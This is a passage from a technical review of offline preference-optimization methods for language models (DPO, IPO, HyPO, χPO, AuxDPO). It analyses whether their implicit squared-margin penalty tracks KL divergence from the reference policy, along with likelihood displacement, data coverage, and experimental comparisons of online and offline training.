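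Tang and colleagues constructed a case in which the squared-margin penalty has misleading minima. The responses are numbers rather than text. The reference policy is a mixture of three normal distributions centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, with weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The data distribution μ is an equally weighted mixture of three narrower normal distributions, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and centres chosen at random between −1 and 1. The trained policy is the reference policy shifted by a constant s, its only parameter.

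Both measures were estimated from 2,000 samples for shifts s between −1 and 1. Both are zero at s = 0, but the penalty has several other local minima, some far from s = 0. Gradient descent on the penalty can therefore settle at a policy that differs greatly from the reference. Such cases turned up within five random simulations.

The repeated peaks explain the extra minima. Suppose half of μ's samples lie near 0 and half near 0.8. A shift of 0.8 moves the reference policy's left peak to 0 and its central peak to 0.8, so the policy again has a peak wherever μ has samples, and the squared-margin penalty is only 0.08. But the right peak has moved to 1.6, where μ has no samples and the reference policy has almost no probability, so the KL divergence is about 9.6. At a shift of 0.7, the penalty is 0.33 and the divergence is 7.7, so gradient descent from there would lower the penalty but raise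 the divergence.

Near s = 0 the two measures still rise and fall together, and Tang and colleagues point out that training always starts there. In the two-peak version, a policy would have to pass through shifts where the penalty reaches about 2 to get to the false minimum. The penalty alone would never move the policy past those shifts, but the linear term of the loss could.

### Optima that abandon the training responses

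The global minima of the DPO loss include policies that almost never produce any response in the dataset. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves this assuming that no response occurs in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response. The loss then approaches its minimum exactly when the rejected responses together lose all their probability while every preferred response keeps some, however little. For a single pair, the loss is the same whether the preferred and rejected responses have probabilities 0.9 and 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ or 9 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻¹³. In the second case, 99.9% of the probability lies on responses outside the data.

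The theorem identifies where the loss is lowest, but training may not end there. If the parameters are logits, the unnormalized log-probabilities that a softmax turns into probabilities, then the margin is the difference between two logits minus a constant. A gradient step raises the preferred response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves all others unchanged. Repeated for long enough, such steps give all the probability to the preferred responses and none to the unseen ones. Plain gradient descent from the reference policy therefore avoids the worrying optima in the theorem's own setting. However, language models don't have a separate parameter for each response, so this result does not directly apply to them.

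The remedy in the same paper is to train a reward model first and then fit βρ to its reward differences with a squared loss. Because the reward model gives finite values, every pair has a finite target margin. An optional term penalizes KL(π_ref, π_θ), which would have reflected the movement in the three-response example. In summarization experiments with a deliberate length bias in the data, these distillation methods beat DPO and IPO whenever the longer summary won at most half of the comparisons. On a dialogue dataset without such a bias, the best variant won 65.8% of comparisons with the starting model, and DPO won 64.2%. DPO with the KL term but without distillation did not outperform the distillation methods.

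### What coverage guarantees

In reinforcement learning theory, coverage describes how well a dataset represents the responses a policy might produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use coverage in *The Importance of Online Data* to separate offline methods from RLHF. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that true rewards are bounded and that the compared responses come from π_ref.

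Their first result concerns KL(π_θ, π_ref), the direction that RLHF penalizes. Suppose π_ref gives the third of three responses zero probability, and DPO learns the rewards of the first two correctly except for a shared error of size e. The probabilities of the first two can then both be exp(−e/β) times their optimal values, which leaves 1 − exp(−e/β) for the third. With e = 0.1 and β = 0.1, that is 63%. The divergence is infinite even though the margin between the first two responses is correct. The same construction works for IPO, whose loss also fixes only the ratio of the first two probabilities.

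A language model's softmax gives every text some probability, so the divergence cannot be infinite. For this case, Song and colleagues prove a result about the opposite direction, KL(π_ref, π_θ), using a response with reference probability 1/n⁴ whose reward DPO overestimates by n. The mean squared error of the learned rewards is only 1/n², but this divergence is at least about n/β − 4 log n, which grows without limit as n increases. For n = 20, β = 1 and equal true rewards, the mean squared error is 0.0025, and the policy gives 99.97% of its probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in 160,000 attempts. KL(π_ref, π_θ) is then 8.0 and KL(π_θ, π_ref) is 12.0.

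These proofs show that a policy can be bad even when its rewards are accurate on the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* objects that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output such a policy.

Song and colleagues also prove upper bounds. If ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward under π_ref, DPO falls short of the best achievable RLHF objective by at most a constant times C√ε, where C is the largest ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) that any policy in the class can reach. If the class contains every distribution, C is one over the smallest reference probability, so the bound is useless for long texts. For RLHF, C covers only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, because if the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL(π_θ, π_ref) is at most 2R/β. This limit does distinguish RLHF from DPO, but it is loose. For R = 1 and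 β = 0.05, it is 40.

### Adding an on-policy KL term

Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the offline pairs and adds λ times an estimate of KL(π_θ, π_ref) from the current policy's own responses. These responses need no labels or reward model. In the experiments, HyPO draws two per prompt and uses each as the baseline for the other. The resulting gradient equals that of ρ²/4 on an unlabelled on-policy pair, by the on-policy gradient identity. HyPO therefore adds the squared-margin penalty that DPO already contains near the reference, but on responses the policy produces.

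Pythia models were trained for one epoch on a dataset of summaries, with β = 0.05 and λ = 0.0001. GPT-4 judged the results, and the figures are averages over three seeds.

| Model | Training | Win rate | KL(π_θ, π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Near the reference, the expanded DPO loss contains the KL divergence with a coefficient of β²/2, or 0.00125 at this β. The coefficient λ on HyPO's explicit KL term is roughly a tenth as large, yet adding the term cut the divergence by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one. If the loss on the offline pairs had already been penalizing the divergence at its nominal strength, adding such a small term should have changed little.

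HyPO also kept the divergence lower than DPO did over five epochs. On general chat, a Llama 3 8B model trained with HyPO scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.75 for DPO and 8.10 before training, but HyPO also penalized length here, so the KL term may not explain the gain over DPO. The extra sampling lengthened training from 3 hours to 18 on chat and from 1–2 hours to 4–5 on summaries, and HyPO's win rates on summaries were still lower than those of online reinforcement learning.

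### How the choice of pairs moves the optimum

Even if the data cover every response, how often each comparison appears can change which policy minimizes the loss. The DPO optimum does not depend on these frequencies if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons link all responses, and the policy can represent any distribution. If raters deviate from Bradley–Terry or the policy can represent only some distributions, the optimum depends on the frequencies.

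If raters prefer response A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 95% of the time, no Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce their preferences. The IPO optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y)/τ), where P(y) is the probability that y beats a random draw from μ. If μ is uniform, P is 0.55 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.32 for C, so IPO favors B most. If the raters' preferences stay the same but C makes up only 10% of μ, with A and B sharing the rest equally, P is 0.533 for A and 0.523 for B, so IPO favors A most.

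The effect matters most when a policy generates its own training data. With a uniform reference policy, a uniform μ and τ = 0.1, the first round gives probabilities of 0.29 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.03 for C. If this policy supplies the responses for a second round with the same reference policy, C almost disappears from the comparisons. P becomes 0.54 for A and 0.50 for B, so A now ranks above B. The optimum can therefore move in every round of the multi-round training that Chen and colleagues analyse.

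*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* examines policies that cannot represent every distribution. DPO then chooses the implicit rewards that the policy can express and whose predicted preferences are closest to the raters' actual preferences. It measures closeness by the KL divergence for each pair, weighted by how often the pair appears in the dataset. If no policy in the class fits all pairs, the most frequent pairs have the most influence on the result.

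The paper's example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, a uniform reference policy, and a single parameter θ that gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. At large β, RLHF would move θ to about −1/(2β), which favors the second response, the best one. If nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO can match those preferences only with θ = 1/β, which raises the probability of the first response and lowers that of the second. At β = 1 the probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the expected reward falls from 1 under the reference policy to 0.85.

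When all three kinds of comparison are equally common, DPO moves θ in the right direction, to −0.43/β. It moves θ in the wrong direction once comparisons of the first response with the third are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds, and more data in the same proportions would not correct this.

The paper concludes that coverage is not sufficient for DPO to succeed, since the uniform reference policy covers all three responses. This does not contradict the upper bound of Song and colleagues, which assumes that the learned rewards are accurate on the data. A policy with one parameter cannot satisfy that assumption here, so DPO fails because its rewards are inaccurate on responses in the data. The result of Song and colleagues concerns a different failure, in which the probabilities of responses missing from the data are unconstrained.

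The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to each training response's implicit reward. A penalty confines the offsets to combinations that would not change the direction of a small RLHF step, so they can account for what the policy cannot represent. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained with AuxDPO on the UltraFeedback preference data correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training.

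### Preferred responses that lose probability

In the three-response example at the start of this section, both compared responses lost probability while the margin stayed at zero. Both can also lose probability while the margin grows, because the rejected response falls further than the preferred one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

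One gradient step shows when this occurs. With g again standing for the gradient of a response's log-probability, a small step on one pair changes the log-ratio of any response y by an amount proportional to

(g_w − g_l) · g(y).

The margin changes in proportion to |g_w − g_l|², so it can only grow. The preferred response loses probability if g_w · g_l exceeds |g_w|², which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions. With a separate logit for each response, training on a single pair always makes the preferred response more likely. Displacement on a single pair therefore comes from shared parameters. By the same calculation, an unseen response gains probability if its gradient has a larger inner product with g_w than with g_l.

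*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* analyzes this for a bag-of-words model, which draws every word independently from one distribution. In an example with a ten-word vocabulary, the preferred response is "very good film" and the rejected response is "very bad film". The responses differ only in "good" and "bad", so training raises the logit of "good", lowers that of "bad" and leaves the other eight unchanged. From a uniform start, the probability of the preferred response rises from 0.001 to 0.0022 at a margin of 3, then falls to 0.00004 at a margin of 10. By then, the probability of "good good good", which no rater saw, has reached 0.85.

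The paper proves that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls at every step. Because that bound starts at 1, the probability itself can rise at first, as it does here. It falls later, and the fall begins sooner when the two responses share most of their words.

Displacement can also be desirable. Song and colleagues give an example in which the best response is missing from the data. Three responses have feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the policy's logits are linear in these features. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and the data compare only the first two responses. (The paper prints the reward weights in the reverse order, which would make the first response the best.) DPO learns that the second feature is valuable and raises the probability of the third response. The second response wins almost every comparison in the data, but with a uniform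 reference policy and β = 10, its probability falls from 0.33 to 0.31, while the third response's rises to 0.49.

The same pattern appeared in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. The data contained 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. Under both DPO and online reinforcement learning, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell while the log-probability of the best response rose. Whether displacement is harmful thus depends on whether the features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses also identify good responses elsewhere, and in the bag-of-words model they did not.

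### Is KL itself too weak?

So far the KL divergence has served as the standard that the offline penalty fails to meet. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the standard is itself too low. A learned reward is accurate on average over responses from π_ref, but what matters is its error on responses from the trained policy. If w = π_θ/π_ref and e is the error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

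E_{π_θ}[|e|] = E_{π_ref}[w|e|] ≤ √(E_{π_ref}[w²]) · √(E_{π_ref}[e²]).

The first factor on the right, √(1 + 2χ²), determines how much the error can grow, where the χ² divergence is ½E_{π_ref}[(w − 1)²]. This factor can be large even when the KL divergence is moderate. In the table at the start of this section, the KL divergence rises from 2.2 to 13.6 as c becomes rarer, while the χ² divergence rises from 4.4 to 490,000. The two divergences agree close to the reference, where both reduce to half the variance of w, and differ only for policies that have moved far from it.

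Huang and colleagues propose χ²-preference optimization (χPO), which replaces log w in the DPO loss with w + log w and clips the resulting differences. The corresponding RLHF objective penalizes the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty alone lets the optimal policy multiply a response's probability by up to exp(10), or about 22,000. The combined penalty reduces this factor to the order of 1 + 1/β = 11.

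An example with four responses shows how DPO and χPO differ. The first response has a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.5. Two rare responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, each have a reference probability of 1/(2n). The fourth has a reward of 0 and the remaining reference probability. With n comparisons, there is a reasonable chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the data can't show which one is good. Suppose the learned reward is higher for the bad one. For n = 10 and β = 0.1, DPO gives that response 94% of the probability, and the policy's expected reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy. χPO gives it 26%, and the expected reward is 0.36. DPO also lowers the probability of every response in the data, which is another harmful case of likelihood displacement.

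The example shows the worst case. If the learned reward were equally likely to favor either rare response, both methods would earn about 0.5 on average. A larger β also protects DPO, which earns 0.33 at β = 0.5 even with the wrong reward. But Huang and colleagues prove that as n grows, no choice of β lets DPO match χPO's guarantee.

Under that guarantee, χPO does nearly as well as any comparison policy π* that the data cover, with a shortfall at most proportional to √(C*/n), where n is the number of pairs and C* is the average of π*/π_ref under π*. For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, pairs sampled from π_ref, a policy class that contains the optimum, and bounded differences in implicit reward between any two responses, including unseen ones.

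The last assumption, a bound on how far implicit rewards can differ, rules out an extreme shift to a very rare response. The χPO loss does not rule it out by itself. In the original example with responses a, b and c, it is just as insensitive to c as the DPO loss, because a and b still have equal ratios and so their difference is zero. Clipping acts only on pairs in the data. If the implicit rewards can differ by at most 2 and β = 0.1, a response can become at most about 18 times as likely while the others stay near their reference probabilities. Under DPO, the same bound would allow a factor of exp(20), or almost half a billion.

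Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summarization using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates averaged over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

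χPO is far less sensitive to a small β and to long training, and it stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. At the best setting for each method, though, the difference of 0.7 points is within the noise. Part of χPO's robustness at equal β simply reflects a stronger penalty.

### Do shared parameters and the starting point limit the drift?

Defenders of offline losses can reply that all these failures require a policy to move far from π_ref, whereas training starts at π_ref and stops after a limited number of steps. A network also cannot shift 99% of its probability to an arbitrary unseen text without changing its behavior on related texts, some of which are in the data.

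The argument from the starting point has good support for short runs. The separate-logit calculation shows that gradient descent can avoid bad optima that the loss does not exclude. Huang and colleagues found that DPO at β = 0.05 was competitive after one epoch but lost 18 points over the next three. Even after one epoch, however, the policy was not close to its starting point in absolute terms, since the DPO models of Song and colleagues had KL divergences of 45 and 69.

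Song and colleagues conclude that shared parameters are essential for DPO to extrapolate well, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They compared their 16-feature simulation with one in which 500 responses shared no parameters and the data covered only half of the responses. In the second simulation, DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered responses regardless of their quality. But with separate logits, a uniform starting policy and plain gradient descent, the changes in the covered logits add up to zero. Because the exponential function is convex, the covered responses then gain probability as a group and the uncovered ones lose it. The reported rise must therefore come from some other feature of the simulation, such as its starting policy or optimizer.

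Shared parameters also cause the drift in the bag-of-words model and in the four-response example, where they extend a wrong inference to responses that are not in the data. Whether linking unseen responses to seen ones in this way restrains the policy or causes it to drift depends on what the responses have in common.

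## Whether the penalty tracked KL in training runs

The squared-margin penalty takes almost no computation during offline training because it needs only the log-probabilities of the pairs in each batch. Measuring KL(π_θ, π_ref) requires fresh samples from the trained policy. Tang and colleagues recorded both while training models to summarize text. The penalty and the divergence moved together when β was large and the penalty stayed small, but they tracked each other less closely when β was small. Even when they moved together, the divergence was roughly twenty times what the near-reference formula predicts.

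### The GPO summarization experiment

The data were human judgements about pairs of summaries, from a public 2020 dataset. The model was T5X "Large", an encoder-decoder with about 700 million parameters. (Another appendix of the GPO paper puts "Large" at 110 million, probably by mistake.) Training used the Adafactor optimizer, a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 32 pairs. The paper gives the run length as 200,000 steps in one place and 20,000 in another. The second figure fits the measurement schedule, which ends at step 20,000.

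The learner (the process that updates the weights) recorded the penalty, presumably on its training batches. A separate evaluator estimated the KL divergence from samples every 200 steps until step 2,000 and every 2,000 steps after that. This gives about 19 measurements per run, excluding the starting point, where both quantities are zero and can't be shown on a logarithmic plot.

Tang and colleagues first plotted the divergence against the penalty for the squared loss, with one trajectory for each β. Related runs on the same task used values of β from 0.01 to 100. With a large β, both quantities stayed low and rose and fell together. With a small β, the penalty grew quickly and was a much weaker indicator of the divergence. Tang and colleagues compare this to their Gaussian counterexample, where the two measures also agree only near the reference.

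They then plotted all six losses, pooling the runs with different β. The patterns were similar, but the divergence varied slightly more under the logistic loss than under most of the others. Curvature at zero margin does not explain this. The Savage loss has the same curvature ratio as the logistic loss, and the hinge loss has none, yet neither stood out.

### What the printed ranges imply

A grey box in the squared-loss plot marks the region where the correlation is better. Inside it, the KL divergence ranges from 10^−0.5 to 10^1.5 and the penalty from 10^−1.5 to 10^0.5. Both ranges span two orders of magnitude, so the two quantities vary equally in relative terms. Tang and colleagues describe the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic, but unless one of the exponents is a misprint, that is correct only for absolute changes. The divergence rises by about 31 and the penalty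 by about 3.1, because the divergence is ten times the penalty at both ends of the ranges.

For independent pairs from π_ref and a policy close to it, the divergence should be a quarter of the average squared margin, or half the penalty. The table compares this predicted ratio with the edges of the box.

| Quantity | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-margin penalty, ½E[ρ²] | 0.032 | 3.2 |
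| Typical (root-mean-square) margin | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| KL predicted near the reference, ¼E[ρ²] | 0.016 | 1.6 |
| Measured KL | 0.32 | 32 |

If the trajectories run roughly from one corner of the plot to the opposite corner, the divergence is proportional to the penalty, as in the theory, but the constant is about 10 instead of ½. At the upper edge of the plot, the log-probability of the policy's own summaries has risen by 32 on average, while the margins in the data are typically 2.5.

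A plausible reason is that both summaries in a pair lose probability to other summaries, and the margin does not measure this shared drop. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that during offline training with the IPO loss on the same dataset, the preferred responses became less likely on average, even as the policy got better at ranking the pairs. The formula's conditions do not hold anyway, because the pairs came from sources other than π_ref and a policy at a divergence of 32 is not near the reference.

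If the gradients scale like the levels, the gap means that the quadratic term restrains the divergence with about a twentieth of its nominal strength. This would fit the HyPO experiments, where an explicit KL term with a tenth of the nominal coefficient reduced the divergence considerably, although those runs used other models.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Correlation within a single run is weak evidence that the penalty restrains the KL divergence. Both start at zero and tend to grow as the policy moves, so they would rise together even if the penalty had no effect. The comparison across β is more informative, because both stayed low in runs with a large β over the same number of steps. But a large β also shrinks the target margin of the squared loss, so the policy did not have to move as far to reach it.

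The paper's text gives no correlation coefficient or fitted slope, so readers must judge the relation by eye from logarithmic plots. On such a plot, two policies with the same penalty and a threefold difference in KL are only half a unit apart. Tang and colleagues also drew the box around the region where agreement looked better, so the agreement inside it is partly a result of that choice.

The box also covers smaller margins than many training runs reach. In the IPO runs with a target margin of 5 described earlier, the average margin was often close to 5, which implies a penalty of at least 12.5, about four times the box's upper edge. The DPO margins in the same study were in the hundreds. The experiment covers only one task and a model that is very small by current standards. The paper cautiously concludes that offline training can enforce a KL constraint, but that doing so may be harder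 than with an explicit penalty. The results support that conclusion. They are better evidence that the penalty and KL are related near the reference than they are for any particular constant.

### KL in early runs with three losses

A few months after the GPO paper, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which measured KL for the offline losses DPO, IPO and SLiC but did not record the penalty. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts and compared the losses at seven values of β. Each run made one pass through 92,000 pairs, whereas 20,000 steps in the GPO experiment would be about seven passes through a dataset of that size.

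For all three losses, the KL divergence at the end of training clearly depended on β, so the losses give developers some control over it. The divergence rose almost continuously during the epoch. This rise does not by itself show that regularization failed, because the optimal policy also lies at some distance from the reference, and a run of about 720 steps may end before reaching it.

At equal β, IPO ended with a lower divergence than DPO and SLiC. Rafailov and colleagues take this as support for the argument that DPO does not enforce its KL constraint effectively. But at equal β, IPO's squared loss regularizes twice as strongly near the reference as DPO's loss, so a fair comparison would give DPO twice the β. Curvature at zero cannot fully explain the result, however, because SLiC's loss has none and SLiC still behaved much like DPO.

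The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences than the larger models under the same settings, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO controlled the divergence best. The constant relating the penalty to the divergence may therefore also depend on model size. If so, the value from the GPO experiment would not apply to larger models.

Rafailov and colleagues also point to the average of −L(y_w), which the margin alone doesn't reveal. If developers first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, these responses resemble samples from π_ref, and the average approximates KL(π_ref, π_θ), the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty. Developers can compute it from held-out pairs without sampling from the trained policy. It rises when both responses in the pairs lose probability, even if the margin stays the same.

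To see where the lost probability goes, they built a small decision tree in which each possible path represents a response. They fine-tuned a recurrent network on three paths and then trained it on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the data, at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The DPO results varied considerably between runs. Training on one pair is an extreme case, but the result shows that the drift can occur without human raters or natural language.

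### Quality at a given KL

None of this shows whether a larger divergence makes a model worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) devised a way to study that question without collecting new human judgements, by replacing the raters with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model. They trained a second, imperfect reward model on the gold model's labels, optimized a policy against the imperfect model, and scored the result with the gold model.

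The GPO paper adapts this setup to offline training. It uses an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel the summarization data and later to judge the trained policies against a strong fixed opponent. As the divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. All six losses produced similar curves, with peaks of similar height at similar divergences. Among offline losses trained on the same data, divergence was therefore a better indicator of a policy's quality than the choice of loss.

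KL is a much poorer guide when the source of the responses changes. In their study of the online–offline gap, Tang and colleagues trained policies with the same IPO loss both offline, on a fixed dataset, and online, on the current policy's own responses. A preference model trained on the fixed dataset labelled the online responses, so the online runs had no additional judgements from the gold model.

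The policies had 770 million parameters, and the study covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The online runs used a single configuration, with β = 0.2 (0.1 in the paper's convention). For the offline runs, Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of steps and β (0.2, 1 or 2). They estimated the divergence by sampling one response to each of 256 training prompts and summing the KL divergences between the two models' next-token distributions over all positions.

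At the same KL divergence, online training generally won more comparisons than offline training. Its best win rate was also higher on all four tasks, with the larger gaps on summarization and helpfulness. Comparing policies at equal KL measures their quality but removes any difference in how well the two methods limit divergence. The offline results also pool runs with different settings, so the comparison cannot show how closely the offline loss followed the KL penalty at a given β.

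### Does on-policy regularization explain the gap?

One of the ablations comes close to testing whether the gradient identity explains the online advantage. Under that identity, the squared-margin penalty on fresh on-policy pairs has the same expected gradient as a multiple of the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run had generated, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run almost exactly. Shuffling keeps the same responses and labels, but they no longer come from the new policy's current distribution.

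Shuffling removed most of the online advantage on every task except chat. A small amount of shuffling did little harm, so the pairs need not come from exactly the current policy. One would expect both results if on-policy pairs regularize better. But shuffling also changes the linear term, which then compares responses that the policy may no longer produce.

A second ablation replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better response of each pair, a loss with no margin and therefore no squared-margin penalty. The gap between online and offline data persisted on two of the three tasks tested, so the penalty cannot be its only cause. However, shuffled online data worked about as well as the online run itself under this loss, whereas the order of the data mattered under IPO. This difference is the study's best hint that off-policy margins cause a problem of their own, but it does not show whether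 the linear or the quadratic term is responsible.

Offline training also gave a better trade-off between win rate and divergence when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy than when both came from later stages of an online run, even though the later responses were better. The near-reference formula likewise assumes pairs from π_ref. Again, the experiment measured the win rate at a given divergence, not how accurately the penalty estimated KL.

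Increasing policy size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly. Ranking accuracy on the dataset's pairs did not explain the gap either. Offline policies ranked about 60–70% of the pairs correctly and online policies slightly under half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Evidently, margins on a fixed dataset can be a poor guide to what a policy generates.

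Rafailov and colleagues found a similar disconnect in their Pythia runs, where neither the training loss nor the ranking accuracy predicted the win rate within a given model size. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence increased. At small β, the best checkpoint often came a quarter of the way through the epoch, after about 180 steps, and the first 150 of those were a warm-up with a reduced learning rate. A formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described the curves well, but a parabola in the square root of the divergence fitted about equally well. Rafailov and colleagues ran each configuration once and evaluated it on 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact position of any peak.

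### Newer comparisons without KL measurements

Later work on larger models confirms the difference in quality. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and, separately, on following instructions. They varied how often the model that generates the training responses receives the latest weights. For comparison, they also ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

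| Training | Math500 (accuracy, %) | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, %) | Arena-Hard (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, even an update every 100 steps was enough to match online DPO, with an accuracy of 58.9%. This agrees with the finding that slightly shuffled data does little harm. On instruction following, the same interval made training unstable.

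Lanchantin and colleagues used the same β for all DPO runs on a task, 0.1 for mathematics and 0.01 for instructions, but they report no KL divergences, so the better models may have moved further from the reference or the same distance in a better direction. On mathematics, the online and partly online runs updated the reference policy during training, so β penalized distance from a changing reference. The one related measurement, the entropy of the next-token distribution, fell sharply in every regime except the offline one. But the offline entropy was measured on responses that the current model did not generate, so it does not show that offline training preserved the model's diversity.

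Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, give a cruder indication of drift. Their models turn a request such as "make it warmer" into two coordinates that control a loudspeaker, and any output in another format is useless. After GRPO, 94% to 100% of outputs had the right format at every β from 0 to 1. After offline DPO, the share ranged from 0% to 98%. They attribute the formatting failures to probability moving to outputs that don't appear in the preference pairs.

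That mechanism is real, but these results are weak evidence for it. At β = 0 the DPO loss is log 2 for every policy, so its gradient is zero and the model should not change. The 0% success rate at that setting is therefore probably that of the starting model with its minimal prompt, not of a model that drifted. Some failures at other values of β may also have occurred because the model never learned the format. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 69% to 10%, the opposite of what one would expect if β only limited drift.

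## What the coefficient β controls

β does more than limit drift. The gradient of a margin loss for one pair, with respect to the model's weights, is

β f'(βρ) ∇ρ,

and β appears in it twice. Inside f' it sets the scale on which the loss bends: a scaled margin of 1 is a margin of 10 at β = 0.1 but of 100 at β = 0.01. In front, it multiplies the size of every gradient. β also has a third role, familiar from the expansion: near zero margin, κβ is the strength of the penalty relative to the preference term. Doubling β doubles the first step away from the reference and halves the margin at which the two terms cancel. In a run of limited length, these effects work against each other.

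Interpreting β as the weight of the KL penalty depends on how rewards are scaled. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, assumes that raters prefer y_1 with probability σ((r_1 − r_2)/s), where a larger s means noisier choices. If the KL penalty has weight λ, the DPO derivation gives β = λ/s. Preference data can determine only this ratio, so β equals the weight of the KL penalty only if rewards are scaled so that s = 1.

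### Testing κ on the GPO sweep

If a loss with coefficient β behaves like IPO's squared loss with coefficient κβ, the best β should be inversely proportional to κ. DPO and the Savage loss would then need twice the β of the squared loss, while the exponential and truncated quadratic losses would need the same β. The hinge loss has κ = 0, so no β would make it match the squared loss.

Tang and colleagues varied β for all six losses on the summarization data relabelled by their 11-billion-parameter preference model. They trained at two learning rates, evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, and used the 90th percentile of the win rates at each β to represent the best performance. The squared and truncated quadratic losses peaked near β = 1, and most of the others peaked near 10.

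For DPO, the direction is right, but the sweep is a weak test of a factor of two because it spanned several orders of magnitude. In discussing another plot of the logistic runs, Tang and colleagues also put the best overall performance at a β of about 1, the same as for the squared loss. The exponential loss is a sharper test because its κ equals that of the squared loss. The median KL divergence during training is also relevant. At large β, its values formed three groups, shown in the third column below. The last column is a calculation explained after the table.

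| Loss | κ | Measured KL at large β | Scaled margin of a unanimous pair at β²t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | 1 | lowest | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 1 | lowest | 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 0 | intermediate | 1 |
| Savage | 1/2 | highest | 4.1 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 1/2 | highest | 6.9 |
| Exponential | 1 | highest | 6.9 |

The curvature ratio κ does not predict which losses restrained the policy most. The exponential loss restrained it about as much as the logistic loss, despite having twice the ratio, and the hinge loss, which has no curvature, restrained it more than either.

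At large β, the tails of the losses predict training better than the expansion around zero, because the scaled margin u leaves the neighbourhood of zero almost immediately. At β = 10, a margin of 0.1 already gives u = 1. For a pair on which the labels always agree, the growth law given earlier for the logistic loss, exp(u) + u = 1 + β²t with t as training time, becomes exp(u) = 1 + β²t under the exponential loss. The extra u soon becomes negligible next to exp(u), and the logistic slope approaches the exponential loss's slope of −exp(−u), so the difference in κ matters only at the start. The Savage loss also keeps raising the margin, though its slope fades faster. The squared, truncated quadratic and hinge losses stop raising it at u = 1.

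The hinge and truncated quadratic losses both become flat at the same scaled margin, so their tails alone do not distinguish them. They differ when labels conflict. If 75% of labels favor one response, the best scaled margin is 0.5 under the squared and truncated quadratic losses and 1 under the hinge loss. The same calculation gives 0.55 for the exponential loss, so if such conflicts were common, it would be near the squared loss. The measured ordering instead suggests that the labels for many pairs in these runs rarely conflicted, which is plausible because a single model produced all of them.

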